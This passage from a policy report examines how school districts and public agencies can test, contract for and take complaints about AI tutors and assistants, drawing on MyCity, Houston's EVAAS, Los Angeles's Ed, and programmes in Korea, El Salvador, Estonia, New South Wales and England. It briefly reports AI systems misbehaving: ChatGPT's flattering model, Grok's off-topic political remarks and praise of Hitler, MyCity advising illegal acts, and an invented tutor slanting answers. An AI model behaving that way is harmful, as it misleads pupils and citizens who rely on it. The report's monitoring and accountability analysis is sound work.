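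Suppose a district sends its tutor 200 questions each school day and the tutor normally refuses 10 of them. By chance alone, the daily number of refusals will vary with a standard deviation of about three. If the district raised an alarm at any result expected only one day in 20, it would get about nine false alarms in a 180-day school year, and its staff would soon ignore them. If it raised an alarm only at 20 or more refusals in a day, it would get a false alarm about once every two years, but it would miss any change that did not roughly double the refusals. At an assumed two cents for each answer and its grading, a year of testing costs $720.

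The daily questions should include ordinary schoolwork. Grok's remarks about South Africa appeared in replies to posts on other subjects, so a question about fractions could have exposed that fault as well as a political question could. The district still needs to run the full set of paired prompts whenever it gets notice of a new version or the daily questions trigger an alarm.

These methods would have performed very differently if a public body's assistant had gone through the incidents of 2025.

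| Method | Grok in July (outdated instructions active for 16 hours) | ChatGPT in April (flattering model, withdrawal begun after three days) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice within seven days | Could arrive after the failure had ended | The same |
| Advance notice | Only if the duty covered instructions and the supplier expected an effect | Probably a notice of the update, without a warning about flattery |
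| Yearly re-verification | Almost certainly too late | The same |
| Fixed model version | No protection, because the model had not changed | Full protection |
| Automatic daily test | A good chance of an alarm within a day | An alarm only if the test included questions about flattery |

Daily testing and a fixed model version work well together, because testing can catch sudden changes to the instructions and a fixed version prevents unannounced changes to the model. The buyer should keep its own copy of the test questions and past answers. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tool to shut down on November 30, 2026, the same day that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire. A customer that used both would have lost its old model and its tool for testing the new one at the same time.

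A district also needs a way to respond to an alarm. GSA's June draft, as Will reports, let the government suspend use of an LLM only until the contractor had dealt with the problem, but its October clause allows suspension at any time. A district with that right could switch off its AI tutor within minutes, but teachers who had planned lessons around it would have no replacement. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep the previous version, including its system prompt and filters, available for at least a month after each change, so that the district can go back to it while someone finds the cause of the problem.

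## How people can challenge answers, approvals and decisions

A district's tests catch only the faults its staff thought to look for. Pupils, parents and benefits applicants will notice others, and the right remedy depends on what they are disputing. A user who gets a wrong or slanted answer wants a correct one. A parent may object that the school should never have approved the product. An applicant who lost a benefit after a caseworker relied on an assistant's summary wants a new decision, which fixing the assistant would not give her. Even if she gets one, the assistant will be just as likely to mislead the next caseworker until it is fixed.

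### Disputing an answer

M-26-04, OMB's federal neutrality memorandum, lets a supplier use a general inbox as its feedback channel. It requires agencies to accept reports from their own users, but not from anyone else. A citizen who gets a bad answer from an agency's public chatbot may therefore be able to complain only to the supplier. The memorandum sets no deadline for dealing with a report and doesn't require anyone to reply.

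The Energy Department's clause goes further. Paragraph (d)(2) requires the supplier to give users a way to report biased, harmful or factually incorrect output, to sort and address the reports, and to give the government periodic summaries if it asks. Paragraph (f)(3)(ii) requires features that let the department log conversations, so that officials can check what the assistant told someone. But this clause, too, sets no deadline for handling individual complaints and doesn't require a reply, and the supplier decides which complaints about its own product come first. The department can demand free corrections only for "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies or for material cases of systematic bias, so a user with one wrong answer depends largely on the supplier's goodwill.

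New York City's MyCity chatbot shows what can happen when nobody has to act on a complaint. The city launched it in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, reporters found that it told businesses they could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal, except that landlords can refuse vouchers in rare cases. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that readers then tried the chatbot and found more errors. The chatbot told a tenants' lawyer that New Yorkers could not withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs. When reporters repeated his question word for word, they got drastically different answers.

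*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, but the city left the chatbot on its official website. The site had a new notice advising visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but a reporter received an answer from the chatbot saying it was suitable for professional business advice. The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take.

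The city took the chatbot down by February 4, 2026, about 22 months after the first reports. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of new mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed the wider MyCity project poorly, including its contracts. Press coverage, a change of mayor and a budget gap led to the chatbot's removal, which came too late for any business that had followed its advice.

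A business owner who kept workers' tips because the chatbot's answer permitted it would still have broken the law, and American courts rarely hold a government to mistaken advice. Private companies, however, can't always pass the risk of a wrong answer to the user. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A public body that wants people to trust its assistant could promise not to fine anyone who relied on an answer in good faith, although it could not cancel what a business owes its workers.

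Correcting an answer is also harder than correcting a page. If an assistant gives a wrong answer one time in ten, an official who asks the question ten times has a 35 percent chance of never seeing the error, which falls to about 4 percent with 30 attempts. Somebody should repeat the question at least 30 times, in several wordings, before closing a complaint.

### Disputing an approval

Textbook procedures let objectors do much more than send in a complaint. Under the rules in the Texas Education Agency's *State Review and Approval of Instructional Materials* (2026), the public can examine an electronic sample of each product under review, and any Texas resident can comment during a 60-day period. The state posts the comments and a list of the alleged errors, and the agency posts publishers' written replies within five working days of receiving them. The board holds a hearing at a meeting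 before the one where it votes.

Publishers must respond to every error that reviewers or members of the public report, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA) Process* (2026). The agency later checks whether they have made the corrections, and the Texas State Board of Education acts on any they have not made. Reports on the board's *IMRA 2024* page list the public's comments and alleged errors beside the publishers' responses, so a parent can see how a publisher responded to her complaint.

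The Texas State Board of Education's *Report on IMRA Cycle 2025 Confirmation of Changes* (2026), a June agenda item, concerned publishers that had missed required changes to their materials or introduced new errors while making them. The proposed motion would give them until July 31 to fix these problems, or until the materials reached teachers and pupils, whichever came first. If they missed the deadline, the agency could start enforcement, including recommending fines, removal from the approved list, or both. Teach the Vote reported that in November the board returned to materials from the same cycle that publishers had revised.

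Even an approved correction can take a long time to reach a classroom. Cave reports that publishers must update digital versions within 30 days, but change printed books only at the next printing. Edison (2026) reports in *Errors in Texas-developed learning materials will cost millions* that taxpayers are paying for the Bluebonnet corrections because the state developed the series. The Texas Education Agency says it has fired the vendor responsible and changed its contracting so that vendors pay for such errors in future. Contracts for AI assistants should also require vendors to pay for their errors.

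A district could adapt the public sample by opening its AI tutor to parents for 60 days before the vote, with the same settings pupils would get. The Markup's readers found new faults in MyCity within days, and a few hundred parents with different politics would probably find some that official testers had missed. A complaint rule in the Texas Administrative Code required the page number of each alleged error, and officials did not review forms that remained incomplete. An AI tutor's answers have no page numbers, so the tutor should give every conversation a reference number that parents can cite in a complaint.

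The Texas rules also let people object to changes made after approval. A publisher must explain a proposed content update, and the agency must post it for at least 30 days before the board can approve it. The rule covers internet products that update for all users at once. A district that applied it to every change in an AI tutor would delay urgent security fixes. A more practical rule would require public notice only for replacement models and new instructions on contested subjects.

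### Withdrawing a child from lessons

A parent who objects to an approval and loses may still want her own child excused. The school board in Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced storybooks with LGBTQ characters and themes for young children. At first it told parents when teachers would use the books and let them withdraw their children, but it ended both practices within a year. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with religious parents in the county who wanted their children excused.

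The court held that the parents were likely to win their claim that this burdened their religious freedom. Until the case ends, the board must notify them before using one of the books, or a similar one, and let their children miss the lesson. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority relied on the books' moral messages, the children's age and the lack of an opt-out. The court also rejected the board's argument that the lessons merely exposed children to ideas.

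The ruling protects religious objections but gives no similar right to a parent who finds a tutor too liberal or conservative on taxes. Courts have not settled how it applies to software, but a tutor that describes what several religions teach about marriage should be much safer legally than one that tells a six-year-old that a family's belief is hurtful.

Advance notice works for a storybook because the teacher knows which day she will read it. With an AI tutor, a child can raise marriage in the middle of a lesson on fractions, so nobody can warn the parents the day before. Excusing the child from using the tutor at all would avoid this problem, but the child would need another way to do the same work. The Montgomery County board found even occasional opt-outs "unworkable", according to CBS News, because some schools had many absences and teachers had to plan other activities. If every lesson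 used the tutor, teachers would need to plan other activities for the whole day.

A school could instead let parents filter out certain subjects, and the tutor would refer their child's questions about them to a teacher or the family. But a filter will miss some answers it should catch and block some harmless ones, and each family's list of blocked subjects would reveal a good deal about its religion. For young children, a better default is a tutor that gives none of them moral verdicts on marriage, sex or religion. The school would then have fewer opt-outs to manage, though it should still offer a non-AI alternative to families who want one.

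### Houston's secret scores

In 2011 the Houston Independent School District began rating teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in pupils' test scores under each teacher with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was. If a teacher's pupils gained three points less than average and the standard error was 1.2 points, she scored −2.5. Scores below −2 fell in the lowest of five bands.

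The district wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). SAS treated its calculations as trade secrets and would not reveal them to the district or the teachers. The district did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had.

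The district admitted that mistakes could happen, but would not promptly correct a teacher's score even after finding a mistake in it. It said that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change other teachers' scores.

The Houston Federation of Teachers sued. Most of the teachers had a legally protected interest in keeping their jobs, so the Constitution entitled them to due process, which includes learning the reasons for a firing in enough detail to show any error. The judge found that the evidence "amply supports" their claim that Houston had denied them this, and he refused to dismiss it, Courthouse News reported. He dismissed their other claims, including the argument that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, and did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that a public body may buy a secret system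 but can't fire people based on scores they have no fair way to challenge.

The two sides settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*), so the claim never went to trial. The national teachers' union AFT reported that the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, create a panel of staff and managers to advise on appraisals, and pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The ruling came from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. But its reasoning applies wherever the government must give reasons before it takes away something the law protects, such as a welfare benefit. It would not help a pupil who simply dislikes an AI assistant's answer.

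For someone disputing an LLM's summary, comparing it with the original documents is far more useful than seeing inside the model, which would help little. If the assistant left a doctor's letter out of its summary of a disability claim, the applicant will quickly notice, as long as the agency shows her the summary the caseworker read.

### Rights to human review

Governments have since written rules for decisions that AI makes or influences. OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers how US federal agencies use AI. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to its federal departments. The European Union's AI Act covers public bodies and private companies.

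| Rule | When it applies | What the affected person gets | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Agencies had until April 3 to comply |
| Canadian directive | A system makes an administrative decision or assists the official who makes it | Notice and an explanation, depending on the likely impact, and information about how to challenge the decision | Older systems had until June 24 to meet requirements added in 2025 |
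| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Negotiators agreed to delay the main high-risk rules until December 2027 |

M-25-21 lets an agency meet the appeals requirement with the process it already has. The agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement for a particular use, for example if meeting it would seriously obstruct important work. The memorandum also dropped the Biden administration's requirement to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. A person who doesn't know that a caseworker used an assistant is unlikely to ask for the summary.

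The biggest gap concerns assistants that help prepare a decision but don't make it. If a caseworker reads a summary and then refuses a claim, the agency can argue that her judgement, not the summary, was the principal basis for the refusal. Paragraph (a)(2) of the Energy Department's clause makes this argument easier by describing all AI output as "advisory only". The Canadian directive avoids the problem by covering systems that assist officials. The EU Act has an exception for some systems that perform only preparatory tasks, and suppliers of summarising tools are likely to rely on it.

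The right in Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and EU negotiators agreed in May to delay the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk. People will probably struggle to rely on it before December 2027. Europe's older data protection law already gives people some rights over decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't refuse a request for an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

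The Canadian directive is the best model for a contract. It requires a department that buys a proprietary system to keep the right to access and test every released version for an audit or court case. That term would have let Houston check its scores. The directive also requires a human to make the final decision in cases with the greatest impact. None of these rules guarantees a good review, however. An appeals officer who reads the same faulty summary as the caseworker may repeat the mistake, so she should read the original file first.

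### What the contract must secure

People can challenge an assistant only if the contract provides for a few practical things:

- a record of the conversation, including any passages the assistant took from connected documents or the web
- the model version, system prompt and filter settings in use at the time
- a deadline for a reasoned reply
- a decision-maker who works for neither the supplier nor the office that configured the assistant
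- published outcomes, without the names of the people who complained

The supplier has to store the settings because it may change them before anyone investigates. Reporters could not find out why MyCity had changed its answer about rent, and suspected that the city was altering it. For a decision about a person, the assistant's summary should go into the case file, where both the applicant and the appeals officer can read it.

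Ten school days is a reasonable deadline for responding to most complaints about answers. Complaints about dangerous advice need a response on the same day, even if that means stopping the assistant from answering questions on a subject until someone has investigated. The supplier should have a shorter deadline for handing over information, so that the public body can meet the deadline it has promised the public.

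The decision-maker may need the supplier's technical help, and the supplier should be able to explain its side. But the supplier has a financial interest in finding that its product worked properly. A district office that wrote the tutor's instructions has a similar conflict of interest. Publishing the outcomes lets other schools check for the same fault and shows whether officials treat complaints from the left and the right alike.

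### One pupil's complaint

Maya, an invented fourteen-year-old, is preparing for a class debate on raising the minimum wage. She asks her district's AI tutor for the case against. It gives her three arguments and follows each with a warning that many economists disagree. A classmate who asked for the case in favour got three arguments and no warnings. Maya presses the report button and writes a sentence about the difference.

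The button saves the conversation and the tutor's settings and gives Maya a reference number. The next morning, the district's complaints officer removes Maya's name from the file and sends each of the two requests to the same version of the tutor 30 times. The tutor adds warnings to 24 of the 30 answers against a higher minimum wage and to five of the 30 in favour, a gap too large to be chance. The officer tells Maya's teacher straight away because the debate is in two days.

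The officer then changes one layer at a time. The gap disappears when she removes the district's system prompt, which tells the tutor to remind pupils that low pay harms families. Someone in the technology office had added that line for a unit on poverty and forgotten it. The office deletes the line, and in a new test the tutor adds warnings to six answers on one side and five on the other.

On the eighth school day, Maya receives an explanation, a new answer and instructions for appealing to a panel if she is still dissatisfied. The logs show that 41 other pupils asked about wages while the line was in use, so their teachers receive a note. The district publishes the test results and the deleted line.

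If the gap had remained with the district's prompt removed, the officer would have sent her results to the supplier with a deadline and added a temporary instruction of her own. If the officer had found no gap, Maya would have received the figures and could still have appealed. With a general inbox, Maya's message would have gone to the supplier, which might have tested its standard product, found nothing wrong and closed the case.

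### Organised complaints

A complaints system gives determined groups a new way to press for what they want. In 2023 *The Washington Post* found that 11 people had filed about 60 percent of the roughly 1,000 school book challenges it examined. Campaigners could similarly question an AI tutor until it produces an objectionable answer, then submit the same complaint about it 500 times.

A district can handle duplicate complaints by testing each alleged fault once and publishing one answer, however many people report it. The full conversation will also show how hard someone had to push the assistant to produce the fault. A long series of leading questions may weaken a complaint but shouldn't disqualify it, since a bored student could ask the same ones.

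The more serious risk is that officials will block a subject to make the complaints stop, much as publishers removed passages that might offend a Texas reviewer. The district should therefore publish every new restriction and accept complaints about refusals on the same terms as complaints about answers.

### Pupils' privacy

Pupils may ask an AI tutor about depression, pregnancy or whether they are gay. In the United States, parents can generally inspect the education records that a school, or a company acting for it, keeps about a child under 18. Stored conversations could count as such records, and a court could order a school to hand them over. Pupils who know this may not ask for help they need.

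The district can reduce the danger by keeping two sets of records for different periods. It could delete ordinary conversations after 30 days unless someone has complained about them. Model versions, prompts and filter settings contain nothing about pupils, so the supplier can store them for years. If a parent discovers in March that an answer from October was faulty, the officer could then put the same question to the October version, as long as the developer still runs that model. The new answer might not match the original word for word, but it would usually reveal a consistent fault.

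Only the complaints officer should be able to connect a conversation to a name, and the contract should stop the supplier from training its models on conversation records. Texas requires approved materials to include a parent portal. For an AI tutor, the portal could let parents put questions to the same version their children use. This would tell parents a lot about the product without exposing what a child has asked it.

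An agency should keep records of a decision for at least as long as the person affected can appeal. If it deleted a benefits summary after 30 days, for example, it would destroy the evidence an applicant needs.

### What the staff time would cost

A rough estimate suggests that most public bodies can afford to investigate every complaint. If a district of 20,000 pupils received one complaint a year for every 200 pupils, it would have 100 to investigate. At three hours each and $50 an hour, they would cost $15,000, or 75 cents a pupil. By comparison, the agency estimates that correcting Bluebonnet will cost just under $5 for each pupil in the affected schools.

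The complaint rate is a guess, and if it were ten times higher, the district would need nearly two full-time staff. Even then, grouping complaints about the same fault would save much of the work. Appeals against decisions take longer because someone has to read the whole file, but agencies already run appeals for most benefits and would mainly need to add the assistant's summary to the papers. A very small district could not justify its own officer, but in Texas it could share one through the regional education service centres, which already give the public access to textbook samples.

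## How school systems choose AI assistants

A parent's chance of changing what an AI tutor tells her child depends partly on who chose the tutor. American districts usually buy their own software. A state or national authority can instead approve products for schools to choose from, a government can sign an agreement with a developer for the whole country, or an education department can build its own assistant.

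| Route | Who decides | What usually gets checked | Where an objector can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| District purchase | The local board, advised by administrators and technology staff | Price, privacy and the supplier's own evidence | District staff and board meetings |
| Official approval | A state board or national ministry, after which schools choose | Curriculum coverage, errors and technical standards | A formal comment period, where the rules provide one |
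| National agreement | Ministers and the developer | Whatever the two sides negotiate | The ministry, unless the agreement names someone else |
| Government-built assistant | The education department | The department's own policies | The department that built it |

### Los Angeles and its chatbot, Ed

Coffey (2026) reports in *Screen Time Concerns Lead to Backlash Against Edtech Vetting Process* that districts often rely on vendors' own data to judge whether software is safe and effective. Kim Whitman, who campaigns against phones in childhood, compared this practice to "nicotine companies vetting their own cigarettes".

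In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the country, launched Ed, a chatbot meant to answer families' questions about grades and upcoming tests in several languages. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said, "We know it will succeed." The district shelved Ed in June after AllHere, the startup that built it, laid off most of its staff. By then the district had spent nearly $3 million, according to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024), and a district spokesperson would not answer questions about how well Ed had performed.

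The contract limited the district's loss. It spread about $6 million over five years, and EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) reported that AllHere had received only about half of that. LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails* reported that the district still owned Ed. The district also stopped payment on a pending invoice. Families could still look up much of the same information without the chatbot.

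But the district had paid half of a five-year price for three months of service. Some of that money presumably went into building the product, which is a reason to tie early payments to working features. The district also owned Ed but had no one to run it. A district spokesperson told LAist that the chatbot would return once its "human-in-the-loop aspect" was back in place. A buyer that depends on a small company needs a second firm, or its own staff, ready to take over.

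Education Week (2024) reported that a whistleblower from the company also raised serious privacy concerns. A privacy term gives a district a legal claim against its supplier, but the claim is worth little if the supplier runs out of money, so the district has to check where pupils' data goes during the contract.

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, and two months later federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud, accusing her of misleading investors about its revenue and customers. The district said it had not known of any red flags. If the prosecutors are right, the company's accounts might have misled the district too, though it could have called some of the customers AllHere listed. In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that the search related to the AllHere contract, according to Education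 Week (2026), but a search does not establish that he did anything wrong.

Parents and teachers criticised the project, but mostly after it had failed. Chapman (2024) reports that within days of the shutdown the school board voted for another AI-powered website, this one on school budgets and pupils' results. People can take objections to an elected board, but they need to hear about a purchase before the board approves it.

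### South Korea's approved AI textbooks

South Korea has come closest to applying textbook approval to AI. Under President Yoon Suk Yeol, the education ministry invited publishers to produce "AI digital textbooks", which combined set lessons with software that adjusted the exercises to each pupil and reported progress to the teacher. Publishers submitted them for official review, as they would a printed book, and 76 titles passed in November 2024.

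Korea's first AI textbooks covered English, maths and computing. After feedback, the ministry dropped plans for Korean and home economics and delayed social studies and science until 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). It also set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers. The subjects most likely to cause political arguments never reached a classroom, so Korea's experience provides no evidence on whether official review would keep history lessons in an AI textbook balanced.

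In December 2024, before pupils had used the AI textbooks, South Korea's National Assembly voted to downgrade them from "textbooks" to "educational materials", which schools do not have to adopt. The government vetoed the bill in January but made the books optional for their first year. Asia Business Daily's *50 Days Until School Starts... AI Textbooks 'Lost Their Way'* reported that publishers were planning legal action, schools did not yet know the subscription fees, and regional education offices' policies depended on the superintendent's stance.

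The books arrived in March 2025. Only 30-odd percent of schools adopted them in the first half of the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed*. Nearly every school in the city of Daegu signed up, but fewer than one in ten did in Sejong. Adoption varied because local officials still decided whether to use what the national ministry had approved.

In June the country elected a president from the party that had opposed the books, and on August 4 the Assembly removed their textbook status again. The new law limits textbooks to printed books and e-books and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology", as The Korea Herald's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025) reported. It took effect immediately. Schools could still use the products as educational materials, but without the legal and financial basis that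 official textbook status had provided. At the start of 2026, AI textbooks were therefore optional software that each school had to choose and find money for.

Publishers said they had invested about 800 billion won, well over $500 million. They also warned of layoffs, according to *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025). Supporters of the law called it a necessary pause in a hasty project, while critics thought it wasted the investment and damaged the country's AI ambitions, according to *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters* (Yoo, 2025).

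The publishers had asked for another trial year. Hwang Geunsik, who chaired their textbook committee, argued in Asia Business Daily that the country could decide the books' legal status once it knew whether they worked. That is a good argument, but it also counts against the ministry's original decision to classify the products as textbooks before trying them in ordinary classrooms. A year of optional use, with published results, would have given the Assembly better evidence for its vote, and publishers might have invested less before they knew whether schools wanted the books.

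### El Salvador's agreement with xAI

On December 11, 2025, President Nayib Bukele announced that El Salvador would bring xAI's Grok into more than 5,000 public schools. The company promised "personalized learning" for over a million pupils, according to the Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025). Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan* reports that the partnership runs for two years and that teachers will also use the tools to plan lessons and grade work. Other governments have made similar deals, including one that will provide ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities, to 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan (Singer, 2026).

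The announcement came five months after Grok praised Hitler on X, so one would expect the agreement to cover what Grok may tell children. The partners said they would fit Grok to the national curriculum and develop teaching data and methods together, but Particle.news' *El Salvador, xAI Set Two-Year Rollout of Grok Tutors* noted that they had not yet given details of audits or data protection. No public term appears to specify how Grok must handle contested political or religious questions, or who will deal with parents' complaints.

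The partners also do not appear to have published figures on use or learning. In April 2026, Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* still described the million pupils as the number the project was "expected to reach".

A national agreement with one developer gives a government more bargaining power than any district has and lets it train every teacher on the same product. But a mistake in the product also reaches every school. If all the Grok tutors share a system prompt, one careless sentence in it could affect a million pupils, and their schools would have no approved alternative to switch to.

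### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia announced its programme, AI Leap, in February 2025 and negotiated with several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. The state pays half the cost and private donors and companies pay the rest, through a foundation that runs the programme. *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* (2025) put the budget at €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026. The first-year budget comes to roughly €130 for each pupil and teacher.

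Teachers got access first. From August 2025, every upper-secondary teacher could use the premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and groups of teachers in each school worked out how to use them. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, 71 percent of teachers had activated their accounts by March 2026, up from 59 percent in December.

Pupils use a different product, a version of ChatGPT Edu that the ministry, Estonian university researchers and OpenAI adapted for them, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. If a pupil asks about the chemical properties of metals, the app prompts her to say what she already knows or to think of a metal that reacts, according to Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. Schools may choose not to take part.

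Apolitical reports that Estonia treated two conditions as non-negotiable. The developer may not train its model on pupils' conversations, and the app must recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the pupil to Estonian support services. These terms are sensible and more than El Salvador has made public, but neither concerns political balance.

The pupils' app spread more slowly than planned. Estonia had meant to start with 20,000 pupils in September 2025. According to Fintech News Baltic (2026), the education minister said in May 2026 that about half of them were using the platform and the rest would join in the summer. In November, Eurydice's *Estonia* reported that the programme was expanding across general and vocational education. These figures count users, so they do not show whether pupils learn more or get balanced answers.

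Negotiating with several developers makes it easier for Estonia to drop one that proves unsatisfactory. Its teachers already know two assistants, so losing one would disrupt them much less than it would teachers in a country that had trained everyone on Grok. Estonia would still have to replace any app used in pupils' lessons that was built on the dropped developer's model.

### New South Wales builds its own

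The education department of New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, designed and owns an assistant called NSWEduChat. The department began a trial in 16 schools in early 2024 and expanded it to 50 in the second term, according to Digital Watch's *NSW expands secure AI platform NSWEduChat across schools*. On October 14, 2025, it opened the assistant to public school pupils in Year 5 and above. Most Year 5 pupils are about ten. iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October* reported that South Australia was extending its own assistant, EdChat, to all public high schools the same week.

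NSWEduChat replies to pupils with guidance and open-ended questions. NSW Government's *NSW to roll out purpose-built AI education tool* lists feedback on writing, brainstorming, and quizzes based on a lesson among the most common uses in the trial. According to the NSW Department of Education's *Unlock the game-changing capabilities of NSWEduChat*, the assistant's data stays in Australia, and only the department can see it. The department writes the system prompt, so a private supplier could not keep it from the department as a trade secret.

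Education departments that build an assistant usually run their own software on a commercial language model, because few could afford to train one. They therefore still need a contract with the model's developer that covers changes and retirement dates. New South Wales also faces the conflict of interest that Texas has with Bluebonnet. A parent who thinks NSWEduChat is slanted has to complain to the department that designed it, unless the state has another body handle complaints.

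### England's product safety standards

England lets schools choose their own AI products but tells suppliers what a safe product should do. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* contains 13 sets of standards. The department first published the standards as "expectations" in January 2025 and added the last four sets on January 19, 2026.

| Item | Products covered | What the supplier should do |
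|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | All | State the purpose, age group and subject, and support claims with evidence |
| Educational use cases | All | Choose from eight categories, such as digital assistant or marking tool |
| Filtering | Pupils' | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages and in images |
| Monitoring and reporting | Pupils' | Log prompts and answers, and alert staff to harmful content or signs that a child is at risk |
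| Security | All | Resist attempts to get round safeguards, and test new versions before release |
| Privacy and data protection | All | Explain the use of data in language pupils understand, and have a lawful basis for any commercial use |
| Intellectual property | All | Get permission before using pupils' or teachers' work commercially, including to train a model |
| Design and testing | All | Test with a realistic range of users, including children for products they use |
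| Governance | All | Assess risks, provide a formal complaints procedure and make safety policies available |
| Cognitive development | Pupils' | Give hints before answers, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt |
| Emotional and social development | Pupils' | Avoid presenting the product as a person, set time limits and report signs of dependence |
| Mental health | Pupils' | Detect distress and direct the pupil to human help |
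| Manipulation | All | Avoid flattery, deception, unjustified confidence, social pressure and steering towards paid options |

None of the 13 standards covers political balance, though some would help a little. The manipulation standard rules out the kind of flattery that ChatGPT showed in April 2025. Under the emotional standard, assistants should avoid phrases such as "I think", which makes them less likely to present opinions as their own. But the invented tutor that added warnings only to arguments against a higher minimum wage could probably meet all 13. English schools must by law present opposing political views fairly, so a head teacher has to check an assistant's political balance separately.

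The cognitive standards would also change how a tester checks for slant. By default, a compliant assistant wouldn't write a pupil's essay arguing for a handgun ban, but would ask for the pupil's own arguments first and then offer hints. It could still be slanted if it gave better hints to one side, and comparing only finished essays would not reveal this. The tester would have to play the pupil for several turns, making matching attempts at arguing each side.

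These standards give far more attention to learning than the American federal rules do. Suppliers should record how often pupils ask the product to do their thinking, publish a plan for its effects on child development, and monitor those effects. But this monitoring creates a detailed record of each child. Products should report how long each pupil uses them and how emotionally engaged the pupil seems, without directly revealing what the pupil wrote. The department tells suppliers to store as little data as possible and restrict access to it, but pupils who know that the software monitors them for signs of distress may still keep quiet.

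It is also unclear how binding the standards are. A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that they set out safeguards developers "must meet", according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026). The document mostly uses "should" and "we expect", and describes how compliance "could help" suppliers obey other laws. It does not appoint anyone to check compliance. Teachmate (2026), a supplier whose chief executive helped the department develop the standards, published its own table of how it meets each one. Oak National Academy, a public body that makes lesson materials, did much the same in Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*. Such tables give a school useful questions to ask, but they are the suppliers' own accounts. A school could make the standards enforceable by copying them into its contract.

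### Whether an assistant counts as instructional material

No American state appears to have put an AI assistant through textbook adoption in 2025 or 2026. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) followed 71 bills on AI in teaching across 27 states up to June 10, and none of the bills it describes would put an assistant through that process.

Several states have taken partial steps. A new Maryland law supports the evaluation and certification of AI tools and aligns purchasing with state guidance. Virginia created a pilot programme whose AI platforms must align with the state's curriculum standards and with "high-quality instructional materials", under the Virginia General Assembly's (2026) definition. A working group in New Mexico proposed a statewide list of vetted tools (New Mexico Legislative Education Study Committee, *Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education*, 2026). Oklahoma's law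 preserves parents' right to withdraw their children from AI tools without an academic penalty.

Vermont came closest to a compulsory check. In March 2026, its house passed a bill to certify educational software. The criteria included compliance with the state curriculum, any advantage over non-digital teaching, and design features such as AI. The Vermont Agency of Education (2026) told senators that the bill had two distinct goals, privacy and effectiveness. The senate replaced certification with a registry and a two-year moratorium on chatbots in schools, but only the registry became law, according to DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*. Suppliers must disclose their privacy policies and school customers, but the law doesn't require anyone to judge whether the products teach well or fairly.

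The *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026), a model law from the advocacy group ExcelinEd, would require suppliers of educational chatbots to monitor accuracy, bias and error rates with defined measures. It would also let parents ask to see their children's conversations.

Existing adoption laws may already cover some assistants. The *Texas Education Code* includes computer software and "on-line services" in its definition of instructional material, and California's definition includes technology-based materials. But the Texas definition begins with "content that conveys the essential knowledge and skills" of a school subject. A maths tutor designed around the state curriculum fits that description fairly well, but a general assistant inside a district's office software probably does not, even if pupils use it for the same homework.

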